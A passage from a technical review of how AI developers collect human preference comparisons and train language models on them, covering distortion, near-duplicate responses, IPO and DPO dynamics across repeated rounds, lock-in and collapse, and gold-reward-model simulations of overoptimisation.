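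Shirali and colleagues also used a real Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as competing responses and estimated each political group's scores from its answers. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability was enough to change which answer ranked first. Respondents had not compared the answers in pairs, so this shows how the rule behaves with realistic disagreement, but not how often developers run into the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of this research, adds that real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because they learn from few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts.

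Pooled comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which hurts poorer students much more than it helps the majority.

More varied candidates don't solve this. Suppose x beats y 60% of the time. Everyone might lean slightly towards x, giving it an average lead of 0.4 points. But if half the raters put x 11.4 points ahead and the other half put y 1.4 points ahead, x still wins 60% of the time, with an average lead of 5 points. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can reliably recover the average score from pooled comparisons, even with only two types of rater, two responses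 and unlimited data. Information about the raters helps, and Shirali and colleagues show how to partly correct DPO if the developer knows which pairs of comparisons came from the same person.

### Near-duplicates

Many of a model's responses are the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding such near-duplicates can change what a reward model learns when it is fitted in the standard way, even if the data give the true win rate for every pair. Voting theorists have long wanted election rules under which adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change the result, and the Borda count also fails this requirement.

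For example, suppose the developer samples the joke, the rambling paragraph, and several near-copies of the sensible paragraph equally often. The sensible paragraph still ranks first with up to six copies, but with eight the joke overtakes it, because a larger share of the sensible paragraph's comparisons are against its own copies and it can win only half of those.

On-policy sampling from a policy with a strong habit produces this kind of unbalanced set. To correct for this, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Near-duplicates then split one weight between them, so adding another copy barely changes the scores.

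In a small test, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic the standard reward model scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted version's scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers designed the test to show the problem, and say it doesn't measure how common near-duplicates are in practice.

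The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and on what counts as a possible answer. If a whole kind of answer is missing, its share of the space goes to the nearest response in the sample, which amounts to assuming that raters would like the missing answer about as much as its neighbour. If an answer is rare, the method gives more weight to the few comparisons available for it, including any that came out wrong by chance.

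### One round of identity preference optimisation

Chen and colleagues worked out how sampling affects a trained policy, and not only the scores behind it. They studied identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates directly instead of fitting Bradley-Terry scores. It rewards the policy for beating responses drawn from the sampling distribution, and subtracts the usual KL penalty with weight β. The best policy is

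$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\right)$$

The sum is the average win rate from the table above. If the reference policy gives all three replies equal probability and β = 0.1, uniform sampling produces a policy that uses the joke 26% of the time and the sensible paragraph 71% of the time. With the same raters and training method, sampling the replies in shares of 45%, 45% and 10% produces a policy that uses the joke 49% of the time and the sensible paragraph 47% of the time.

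Chen and colleagues prove that for any sampling distribution fixed in advance, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank first the response that beats all others. There are also preferences for which majority vote gives a consistent ranking from best to worst, but IPO fails to follow it. In some of these cases, IPO can rank the best response anywhere except last, depending only on the sampling. In others, no sampling distribution that includes every response gives the full correct order.

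Results are better if the developer can adapt the sampling to the preferences. When one response beats all the others, sampling it nearly all the time makes it the policy's most likely answer, because every other response's average win rate is then close to its win rate against that response, which is below one half. When no response beats all the others, suitable sampling can still favour the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it.

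This gives some support to on-policy sampling, since a good policy already produces mostly good responses. But the developer has to know roughly what raters prefer before choosing a distribution that would reveal those preferences. Heavy sampling of one response also wastes comparisons. In the table row where the joke makes up 90% of the samples, about four pairs in five contain two replies of the same kind. The ranking is right with unlimited data, but a developer with a limited budget learns little about the other responses.

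IPO gets the order right under any sampling for a broad class of preferences, which Chen and colleagues call strongly transitive. In this class, the majority for one response over another is at least as large as the majority between either of them and any response ranked in between. The class includes all preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The preferences among the three replies aren't strongly transitive, because A beats C by a smaller majority than B does.

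Sampling can still change how concentrated the policy becomes. Suppose one good response is a point ahead of another in Bradley-Terry score, and many bad responses are six points below the weaker good one. Both good responses beat the bad ones more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with bad responses hardly distinguish the two good ones. Suppose also that the good responses are sampled equally often, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1. IPO then favours the better one by 62 to 38 if bad responses make up 80% of the samples, and by 89 to 11 if they make up only 10%.

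Chen and colleagues prove this more generally for strongly transitive preferences. When sampling shifts towards higher-ranked responses, the gap between two responses widens if the better one's advantage is larger against strong opponents than against weak ones. They show that this condition holds among the good responses when there are a few of them and a long tail of bad ones, which they consider common in practice. On-policy sampling shifts towards higher-ranked responses as the policy improves.

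The policy becomes concentrated, but on a response that raters favour. In the example, they prefer the leading response 73% of the time, and it ranks first under both sampling distributions. Chen and colleagues report a similar effect for DPO. With unlimited data, that effect can occur only where preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. They also analyse what happens when each policy supplies the next round's candidates.

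### How much users can lose

A wrong ranking may matter very little if users like the two responses almost equally, so Gölz and colleagues measure the loss to users directly. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach by the average utility that a method's policy achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of the average utility that was possible.

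Some distortion is unavoidable if each rater makes one comparison. Write s for how closely raters' choices follow their utilities, so that a rater prefers i to j with probability σ(s(u_i − u_j)). Gölz and colleagues prove that with many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

They suggest s = 4.6 as a plausible value, which means a rater picks their least favourite response over their favourite once in a hundred times. The formula then gives 2.34. The loss arises because stronger preferences don't get proportionally more votes. At s = 4.6, a preference of 1 is ten times as strong as a preference of 0.1 but moves the win rate only about four times as far from one half.

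Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lowest possible distortion. It searches for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average. In the example with three replies and no KL penalty, that policy would always choose the joke. Given the win rate for every pair, its result doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared. Standard RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion even without a KL limit, though at s = 4.6 its distortion is at most 5.5.

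With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which raters mostly compare responses that the policy can't use. Suppose 96% of users love response c, get a utility of 0.22 from response a, and get nothing from response b, while the other 4% care only about b. If nearly every comparison involves c, then b wins 4.9% of its comparisons and a wins 4.6%, so the reward model scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps the policy from using it, so training settles on b. The average utility of b is 0.04, about a fifth of the average utility of a.

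Raters shown a and b together would have chosen a 70% of the time. On-policy sampling would have given them that choice, because this reference policy produces almost nothing but a and b. So the most alarming result about RLHF's distortion, if anything, supports sampling from the current policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the candidates come from the reference policy, as they usually do in a first on-policy round.

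They also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently. This applies to some sets of preferences and some ways of choosing pairs, so it doesn't show that negatively correlated sampling is harmful. But developers who deliberately pair responses to add variety can't rely on the guarantees for independent draws.

A later paper that shares an author with this one, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more favourable to RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues describe RLHF in their title as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They respond to the exponential result with a finer analysis of RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer limits how extreme a score can be, and focus on the mismatch between the candidates and the outputs of the model before RLHF.

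Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee for Nash learning to groups of users. Their method can give different groups different responses. As data accumulate, it meets the same bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

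All of these guarantees compare a policy with the best policy that uses only the listed responses and stays within the KL limit. They therefore don't count the loss to someone who wants a mamey but can choose only between an apple and a banana. If everyone gets the better of the two fruits, the distortion is 1, however much they would all have preferred a mamey.

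## Theory: what happens when the rounds repeat

Most results so far describe a single round. When the rounds repeat, a small effect could build up or cancel out. Chen and colleagues work out which happens under identity preference optimisation (IPO).

### The update rule

In their model, α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the developer keeps one fixed reference, and at α = 1 the developer resets it to the latest policy after every round. The on-policy share, λ, is the fraction of candidates that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source, π_0, such as an older model. The strength of each update is η, which equals 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. (Chen and colleagues use the letter β for the update strength itself, which would clash with the earlier formulas.) The policy then changes from round t to the next as follows:

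$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \propto \pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\sum_j \mu_t(j)\,P_{ij}\Big), \qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

As before, P_ij is the chance that a rater picks response i over response j, and the sum is i's average win rate against the candidates. Each round starts from a blend of the current policy and the fixed reference, and raises the probability of the responses that win most often.

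In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers in prose 2% of the time and in bullet points otherwise, while raters prefer prose 60% of the time. The developer uses this starting model as the fixed reference and sets η to 10. The change is easiest to follow in the log-odds of prose, the logarithm of the ratio of prose answers to bulleted ones. The log-odds start at −3.89 and reach zero when the two formats are equally common.

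Prose has an average win rate ten points higher than bullets whatever the candidates are. Against bullets, prose wins 60% of the time and bullets tie with themselves at 50%. Against prose, the figures are 50% and 40%. Each update therefore adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the log-odds:

$$\ell_{t+1}=\alpha\,\ell_t+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}+1$$

The share of prose then depends on α:

| α | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
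|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 24% | 47% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 39% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 53% | 99.8% | 100% |

If the reference follows the model fully, prose overtakes bullets in the fourth round. If the reference stays fixed, the assistant keeps using bullets 95% of the time, although most raters vote for prose in every round. The fixed reference preserves the habit here. The on-policy share λ has dropped out of the formula, so the habit would persist even if none of the candidates came from the current model.

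The exact figures depend on the method. IPO uses the ten-point margin, while DPO and standard RLHF use the log-odds of the win rate, which are 0.41 here. At the same setting, DPO and RLHF would raise the share of prose to 54% in a single round, even with a fixed reference.

All of this assumes the developer knows raters' preferences exactly. With a limited number of comparisons, λ would matter again, because an on-policy candidate set would seldom contain prose.

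### Whether the starting model matters

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a single end point, whatever policy it starts from, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|<1$$

The last factor is the largest singular value of the win-rate table after subtracting one half from each entry. It is zero when raters are indifferent between all responses and grows as their preferences get stronger or the number of responses increases. Less aggressive updates, a lower on-policy share and a more stable reference all make the condition easier to meet.

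The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and it can be very strict. With 100 responses, α = 0.5 and fully on-policy sampling, guaranteeing convergence for every possible set of preferences would require η below about 0.02, or a KL weight above about 50. Many loops that violate the condition still converge. The prose example with α = 0.5 and λ = 1 narrowly fails it but settles at 13%.

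When the condition holds, the end point does not depend on the first policy. That policy's influence on the log-odds is multiplied by α each round, so with α = 0.5 less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. But different first policies reach the same end point only if the reference policy and the off-policy source are the same. If the assistant had started with 98% prose and kept the bulleted model as its reference, it would also have ended up with 13% prose, against the raters' wishes.

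In practice, developers usually use the starting model as the reference, so changing one changes the other. Suppose one developer starts from the bulleted model and another from a model that uses prose 98% of the time, and each keeps its starting model as the reference. With α = 0.5 and the same raters and methods, the first model ends up using prose 13% of the time and the second 99.7%. This is lasting path dependence, and the first model still mostly uses bullets even though most raters voted against them.

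This resembles lock-in, but it can happen without a gap in coverage. The raters' preference for prose is fully known, but the KL penalty outweighs it. Weakening the penalty or updating the reference policy would change the model's behaviour, but showing the raters more prose would not. Anyone who finds an old habit in a model after many rounds would have to check the reference policy before attributing the habit to the candidate sets.

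### When preferences go in circles

Majority preferences don't always produce a ranking. Raters might prefer brief answers to warm ones, warm answers to thorough ones, and thorough answers to brief ones. This can happen when different people care about different qualities, even if each person's preferences are consistent.

With on-policy sampling, the policy may then cycle among the three kinds of answer. When most of its answers are brief, most comparisons are against brief answers, and thorough answers do best. The policy becomes more thorough, which gives warm answers the advantage, and as warm answers become more common, brief ones return. If all the candidates came from a fixed, even mix of the three, each kind would have the same average win rate and nothing would drive the cycle.

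Chen and colleagues analyse the symmetric case, in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a and both the fixed reference and the off-policy source are an even mix. The even mix is then an equilibrium, but nearby policies move away from it and keep oscillating if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1$$

As an example, take majorities of 60 to 40, fully on-policy sampling and η = 10. If the reference follows the policy completely (α = 1), a small departure from the even mix grows by about 15% per round at first, and a full cycle takes around twelve rounds. If α = 0.5, the departure shrinks by about a quarter each round, and the policy returns to the even mix. Whenever α = 1, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the equilibrium unstable. DPO has a similar stability condition, but the same margin has four times as much effect.

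Cycling is nearly the opposite of lock-in, since no early habit lasts. But two developers who stopped training at different points in the cycle would release assistants with different styles. Someone who compared only the released models might mistake this difference for path dependence, though a few more rounds would have reversed it.

### Collapse onto the favourite

When raters' preferences form a strict and strongly transitive ranking, repeated rounds can remove nearly all variety from the policy's responses. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference follows the policy fully and some candidates come from the off-policy source, the top-ranked response's share approaches 100%, and entropy falls in every round after some point. Each round increases that response's lead, and no fixed reference pulls the policy back.

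If α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the policy can still come close to collapse. Chen and colleagues state that the favourite's share eventually stays above

$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\frac{\eta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\big)-1}, \qquad \delta=(1-\lambda)\,\min_i\sum_j\pi_0(j)\,\big(P_{ij}-P_{i+1,j}\big)$$

where responses are numbered from best to worst. The quantity δ is the smallest gap in average win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured on the off-policy candidates and multiplied by their share. Strong updates and a reference that follows the policy closely push the bound towards 100%.

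The bound is less useful for judging on-policy sampling. It contains λ(1 − λ), which goes to zero both when almost no candidates are on-policy and when almost all of them are. At either extreme, the lower bound is negative, so it rules nothing out. This happens because the proof counts only the favourite's advantage among off-policy candidates. Variety is not necessarily safe at the extremes, since the policy in the prose example concentrates equally fast at every value of λ.

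The formula also leaves out the reference policy's log-odds, though the proof and the corresponding result for DPO both include them. The omission matters when the reference gives very low probability to the response raters like best. If the reference used prose once in 100,000 answers, with α = 0.9, η = 10 and half the candidates on-policy, the share of prose would be at least 60% under the stated bound, but the update rule settles at 18%. The stated bound holds when the reference policy ranks responses in the same order as the raters, or gives them all equal probability.

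For a similar reason, one of the paper's practical conclusions seems too strong. Chen and colleagues write that a diverse reference or off-policy source can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because successive rounds dilute the influence of anything fixed. The rounds do dilute the influence of the first policy. But if α is below 1, the fixed reference enters the calculation again each round, and its log-odds carry over to the end point in full.

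Even a complete collapse differs from lock-in, because the policy collapses onto the response that raters rank highest, which need not be the one that was most common at the start. With α = 1, prose takes over even though it starts at a 2% share. It would pass 50% after twelve rounds even if it started at one answer in 100,000. The first model's habit of using bullets disappears, although 40% of raters prefer them.

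The weak point is that this assumes exact preferences. If one answer in 100,000 is prose, a batch of a thousand on-policy pairs has about a 2% chance of containing any, so in practice a developer would probably have no votes for prose to start those twelve rounds.

### Tests on human ratings

Chen and colleagues ran these dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 responses that people had scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they chose one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. They kept the 4,924 sets of preferences that were strongly transitive and the 118 that were cyclic, and ran 3,000 updates on each. These tests show how the equations behave with realistic win rates, since they didn't involve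 training a language model.

The results broadly agree with the theory. On the cyclic sets, larger values of α and η produced larger swings on average, with a lot of variation between sets. On the transitive sets, the same changes brought entropy close to zero. But the cycles came partly from how the researchers built the preferences, since one pair might be compared on verbosity and the next on correctness. Raters asked which response is better overall might produce more or fewer cycles.

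The evidence that on-policy sampling contributes to concentration is weaker than it looks. The main results treat η and λ as one product, but the researchers varied only η and kept λ at 0.5. When they varied the two separately, a larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy on the transitive sets under both IPO and DPO. This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' claim that on-policy sampling is one of the causes of concentration.

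These tests also can't show lock-in. Every run began with all four responses at 25%, and the fixed reference was the same even mix, so there was no early bias to preserve. The researchers found the same general patterns with noisy preferences, using five simulated votes for every pair. But they drew the votes once, before the first round, and gave rare and common responses the same number. In actual on-policy collection, a response gets fewer votes as the policy produces it less often.

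### Retraining on what people keep

A related body of theory, which started with image generators, studies models trained directly on outputs people have selected. Midjourney users, for example, receive four images for each prompt and can enlarge their favourite. The enlarged images have gone into a public dataset that others can use for training. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if each new model learns only from such favourites.

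In this model, a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's score. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to sets of more than two. The next model learns to match the distribution of picks exactly. An output's probability can therefore grow by at most a factor of K per round, which slows the process when K is small.

Suppose a model is repeatedly trained on the answers raters choose, and raters prefer prose to bullets 60% of the time. Prose takes 21 rounds to grow from 2% of answers to more than half if raters choose between two answers at a time, and ten rounds if they choose from very large sets. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit of large sets, t rounds of this process give the same policy as a single round of RLHF with a KL penalty weight of 1/t. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty,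 even though the procedure doesn't include one.

They also prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. If nearly all outputs are equally good, the variance is small, and so is the guaranteed gain. In the prose example, the guaranteed gain is about 13 times as large when the formats are equally common as when only 2% of outputs are prose. A strong early habit therefore delays improvement but doesn't prevent it, as long as the alternative sometimes appears.

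In the limit, only the first model's highest-scoring outputs survive, in the same relative proportions as at the start. A better kind of answer that the first model never produces can't be selected, so it stays missing, which is a loss to users. If several answers tie for the highest score, the one that was most common at the start stays the most common, but this is harmless because people like the tied answers equally.

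Mixing in a fixed set of reference data each round changes this. Ferbach and colleagues prove that average e^r still ends up above its initial level, and that the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference distribution. They value this bound as protection against instability, but it can also preserve a habit. Suppose the reference data has the same 2% share of prose as the first model, and people choose between pairs. Prose settles at 2.5% if reference data makes up half of each round's training data, at 8% if it makes up a fifth, and at 47% if it makes up a tenth. The fixed data pulls the model toward the reference distribution, much as the fixed reference policy does in IPO.

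This theory fits rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, better than it fits RLHF from comparisons. In the theory, raters select every training example by picking their favourite response, and the other responses are discarded. A reward model may help a rare response by generalising from similar ones, but it also introduces errors that the theory leaves out.

### Two filters in a row

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) add a second selector. The model's owner chooses which outputs the next model learns from. The public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share and keep, and those outputs are added to the dataset for later rounds. Both choose according to fixed scores. As the rounds continue, selected outputs come to make up nearly all of the data.

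The outcome depends on how much the owner's and the public's favourites overlap, and Falahati and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the favourites are identical, everything else disappears exponentially fast. If they overlap only partly, only the shared favourites survive. For example, if the owner likes short prose and short lists equally, while the public likes short prose and long prose equally, the model ends up writing only short prose, even if short prose was rare at first.

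If the owner and the public have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences decide only among those. If the public likes long prose best but prefers short prose to lists, short prose survives. This result seems to depend on how the theoretical model treats the two groups, because the owner's selection goes straight into the next trained model, while the public's goes into the dataset. If both selections affected the trained model equally in every round, and people chose from very large sets, the answer with the highest combined score would survive, whichever group chose first.

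Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can keep some of each side's exclusive favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model. They conclude that designers must accept less variety, unequal influence or "historical lock-in".

That last phrase has a narrower meaning than "lock-in" does in this report. In all three cases, the starting model affects only the proportions of the surviving answers, and both sides are indifferent between those answers. If only one answer survives, the starting model has no effect, as long as it could produce that answer.

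The two filters also don't match the usual parties in preference collection, because paid raters follow the developer's instructions and users mostly see the finished model. The theory would apply more directly if a developer selected responses for training and later collected the ones users liked or shared.

### Several tastes, several models

Variety can last if selection alternates between people's preferences instead of applying them as successive filters. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies selection that switches between several reward functions, and proves that under certain conditions the model settles on a stable mixture of the outputs each one favours. The mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, meaning it maximises a weighted product of the benefits to each side. In the paper's experiments with images and text, variety fell quickly when one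 objective, such as harmlessness, dominated. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, covers both arrangements and concludes that how preferences are combined matters as much as which preferences are present.

The number of outputs people see at once can determine whether a minority preference survives. Suppose that 30% of people pick prose whenever it is available, and the other 70% do the same with bullets. When prose is rare, a set of K answers is about K times as likely to contain it as a single answer is, and people pick prose from 30% of the sets that contain it. With pairs, the share of prose is multiplied by about 0.6 each round and dies out. With sets of four, it is multiplied by about 1.2 at first and eventually settles at about 12%. With sets of nine, it settles at about 29%, close to the minority's share of the population.

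When each person's pick becomes training text, the minority contributes examples of what it likes, which protects its preferences. That protection disappears if the developer instead trains a single reward model on the same people's choices, because the minority's votes then only reduce the majority's margin.

Models also learn from each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses several models that train on one another's selected data, where each selection may reflect different preferences. Stronger selection always brings a single isolated model closer to what its selectors want. When several models interact, a change in one affects the others, whose outputs then affect the first. This feedback can weaken the benefit of selection or even reverse it. The risk is greatest when developers fine-tune on text from other models, and smaller when another model only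 supplies candidates for comparison, because raters can reject those.

All but one of these theories assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and lost variety as the main risks. It treats reference data as a stabiliser and gives a method for choosing which data to mix in and how much. The experiments use small image models and GPT-2, an early language model, and can't show how much real users' tastes change. But if people do come to like what they are used to, the direct test for lock-in becomes harder to interpret. Raters who have spent years reading bulleted answers might choose them over prose in a fair comparison, even if they would have chosen prose at the start.

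## Simulations: whether early reward-model errors persist

The theory so far mostly assumes that the developer knows raters' preferences exactly, or could work them out with enough comparisons. A real reward model learns from limited data and makes errors. When a developer collects comparisons in rounds, the next round may correct such an error or leave it in place.

Whether early reward-model errors persist is hard to test with human raters, because they are expensive and nobody knows the true quality of every response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the use of a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The gold model chooses between responses, a second reward model (the proxy) learns from those choices, and the policy trains against the proxy. Researchers can use the gold model to score any response at any time. If the proxy's scores keep rising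 while the gold scores fall, the policy is overoptimised.

Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. If the proxy could copy the gold model perfectly, enough data would remove every error, and the simulation's results would be too optimistic.

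Overoptimisation also occurs outside simulations. Lambert, in his course on RLHF, describes it as the recurring shape of training runs.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues used this design to study repeated rounds. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 million or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating preference collection. They fine-tuned the initial model on 10,000 instructions, used 20,000 for the comparisons and a separate 20,000 for reinforcement learning, and kept 2,000 for testing. Each experiment ran for four rounds, with at least four random seeds per condition.

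The simulations compared the options described earlier for handling old comparisons (keep only the newest, pool all of them, or sample equally from each round) and for choosing starting weights. They also varied the reward signal. The policy could train against the latest reward model, the average score from every round's model, the lowest score from any of them, or a single model made by averaging their weights.

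Wolf and colleagues plotted the gold scores against the policy's KL distance from the initial model, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Their responses could run to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). At that length, 200 nats means that the policy gives each token it writes about 2.2 times the probability the initial model would have given it. The main results were:

| Condition | Gold score |
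|---|---|
| One round only | Falls below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Restart from the initial model, pool all comparisons | Stays positive, and is highest overall, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Restart from the initial model, sample from each round | Stays positive, somewhat below pooling |
| Restart from the initial model, newest comparisons only | Stays positive, slightly below sampling |
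| Start from a blend of weights | Improves on average over the rounds, but stays below restarting |
| Start from the latest policy | Average never rises above zero in the third and fourth rounds |

Zero is an arbitrary point on this scale, so only the differences between conditions matter.

In the best condition, repeated rounds mostly corrected reward-model errors. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same distance from the initial model. The gains slowed as the gap closed and began to flatten after three rounds.

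Some errors remained, and the average scores partly hid them, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. The two distributions became more similar as the policy moved towards the kind of responses in the reward model's training data, then less similar as it moved away from them. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. Each new batch of comparisons seems to have corrected the errors the previous policy had exposed, but further training then exposed new errors on responses less like the training data. An early error about a response that no later policy gives could not have been corrected this way.

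How worrying the first-round failure is depends on the distances involved. Dong and colleagues' figure for Anthropic, an average probability ratio above e^25, corresponds to a distance of about 25 nats. The collapse in the simulation came at eight times that distance, and the different ways of combining reward models performed about equally well up to 50 nats. Distances aren't strictly comparable between models of different sizes or responses of different lengths. Still, a developer who stops early may never reach the distances at which the way of combining reward models makes much difference.

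### Old comparisons, old reward models and old weights

Using stored comparisons from earlier rounds helped here, probably mostly because it provided more data. Sampling equally from every round was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone, while pooling all the comparisons was clearly better than both. Wolf and colleagues also tried including every prompt exactly once in the sample, which made only a modest difference.

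Reusing old comparisons is safer in this simulation than it might be in practice, because the gold model's preferences never change and a choice from the first round is as valid as one from the fourth. Anthropic's crowdworkers changed during its project, and a developer may also rewrite its instructions to raters. Pooling comparisons from different rounds would then combine judgments made by slightly different standards.

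Keeping old reward models helped less than pooling the comparisons. With the smaller proxies, averaging the models' scores or weights did little better than using the latest model alone. With the larger proxies, using either the average or the lowest score improved results substantially, and by the fourth round both methods did nearly as well as pooling.

The lowest-score rule could nevertheless preserve an early mistake. Suppose that four reward models all give bulleted answers a score of zero. The first wrongly gives prose −2, and the other three give it +1. Prose has the higher average, at 0.25, but its lowest score is −2, so the first round's error makes the rule rank bulleted answers above prose. Wolf and colleagues tested the rule's effect on overall quality, but not on individual errors like this one.

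Starting weights made the biggest difference. Policies that began each round from the initial model kept improving, while those that continued from the latest weights overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Both conditions used comparisons sampled from all the rounds, so the later reward models were trained partly on earlier and more varied responses. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a fall in entropy after prolonged optimisation.

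This is the closest any of these results comes to lock-in. The blended policies improved on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly still failed to recover. Chance differences in early rounds led to lasting differences between runs with the same initial model, gold model and method. The stuck policies also received lower scores from the gold model than the ones that restarted, so they had missed something that would have scored higher.

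Two things weaken the comparison. First, a policy that keeps its weights has had roughly four times as much training by the fourth round, so some of the damage may come from the extra optimisation rather than from the weights each round started with. Second, four rounds is a short time for judging whether a failure is permanent. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might catch up after more rounds, since restarting discards the policy's gains and limits how far it can improve. They also found that blending benefited considerably from larger reward models.

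The safest combination against early errors in this simulation is the one Anthropic used in 2022, which pools comparisons and starts each policy afresh. It protects against errors that arise during the rounds, but not against habits of the initial model. Wolf and colleagues did not vary the reference policy separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about its effect.

Wolf and colleagues also relate their loop to performative prediction, the theory of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. A reward model is stable in this sense if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons from that policy and retraining produces the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees convergence to a single stable reward model from any starting point, provided that the loss is smooth and strongly convex (so that it has one minimum) and that a small change in the reward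 model changes the policy's responses only a little. They point out that proximal policy optimisation generally violates the last condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different best policy. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out path dependence. A stable reward model also needs to be accurate only on its own policy's responses, so one that underrates prose could remain stable if its policy writes only bullets.

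### How a policy changes its next reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so changing the policy affects its future score by changing both which responses are scored and the reward model that scores them. Standard algorithms account only for the change in responses, because they treat the reward model as fixed while the policy trains.

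To work out the second effect, suppose that one response becomes slightly more common. It then carries slightly more weight in the reward model's training data, and retraining moves the reward model's parameters. An influence function, a tool from statistics, gives the size and direction of that movement:

$$I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y)$$

Here φ stands for the reward model's parameters, and the gradient of the loss ℓ shows how the response pulls on them. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how firmly the rest of the data hold them in place. The next step is to multiply this movement by ḡ, the rate at which the policy's average score changes as the parameters change. Adding the result to the current reward gives what Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

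$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

The second part, the steering term, is positive if making the response more common would raise the policy's average score after retraining, and negative if doing so would lower that score.

An example with bullets and prose shows why this can help. Gauthier and colleagues first develop the theory for a simplified case in which the reward model is trained with squared error on a direct score for each response. Suppose that 90% of a policy's answers use bullets, that a bulleted answer is worth one point and a prose answer two, and that the reward model can't distinguish the two formats. It minimises its error by giving every answer the average score, 1.1 points. Standard training then favours neither format, so the policy keeps using mostly bullets, even though the data included the higher scores for prose.

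Another bulleted answer would pull the average down towards 1, so its steering term is −0.1. Another prose answer would pull the average up towards 2, so its steering term is +0.9. The effective rewards therefore equal the true values, 1 for bullets and 2 for prose.

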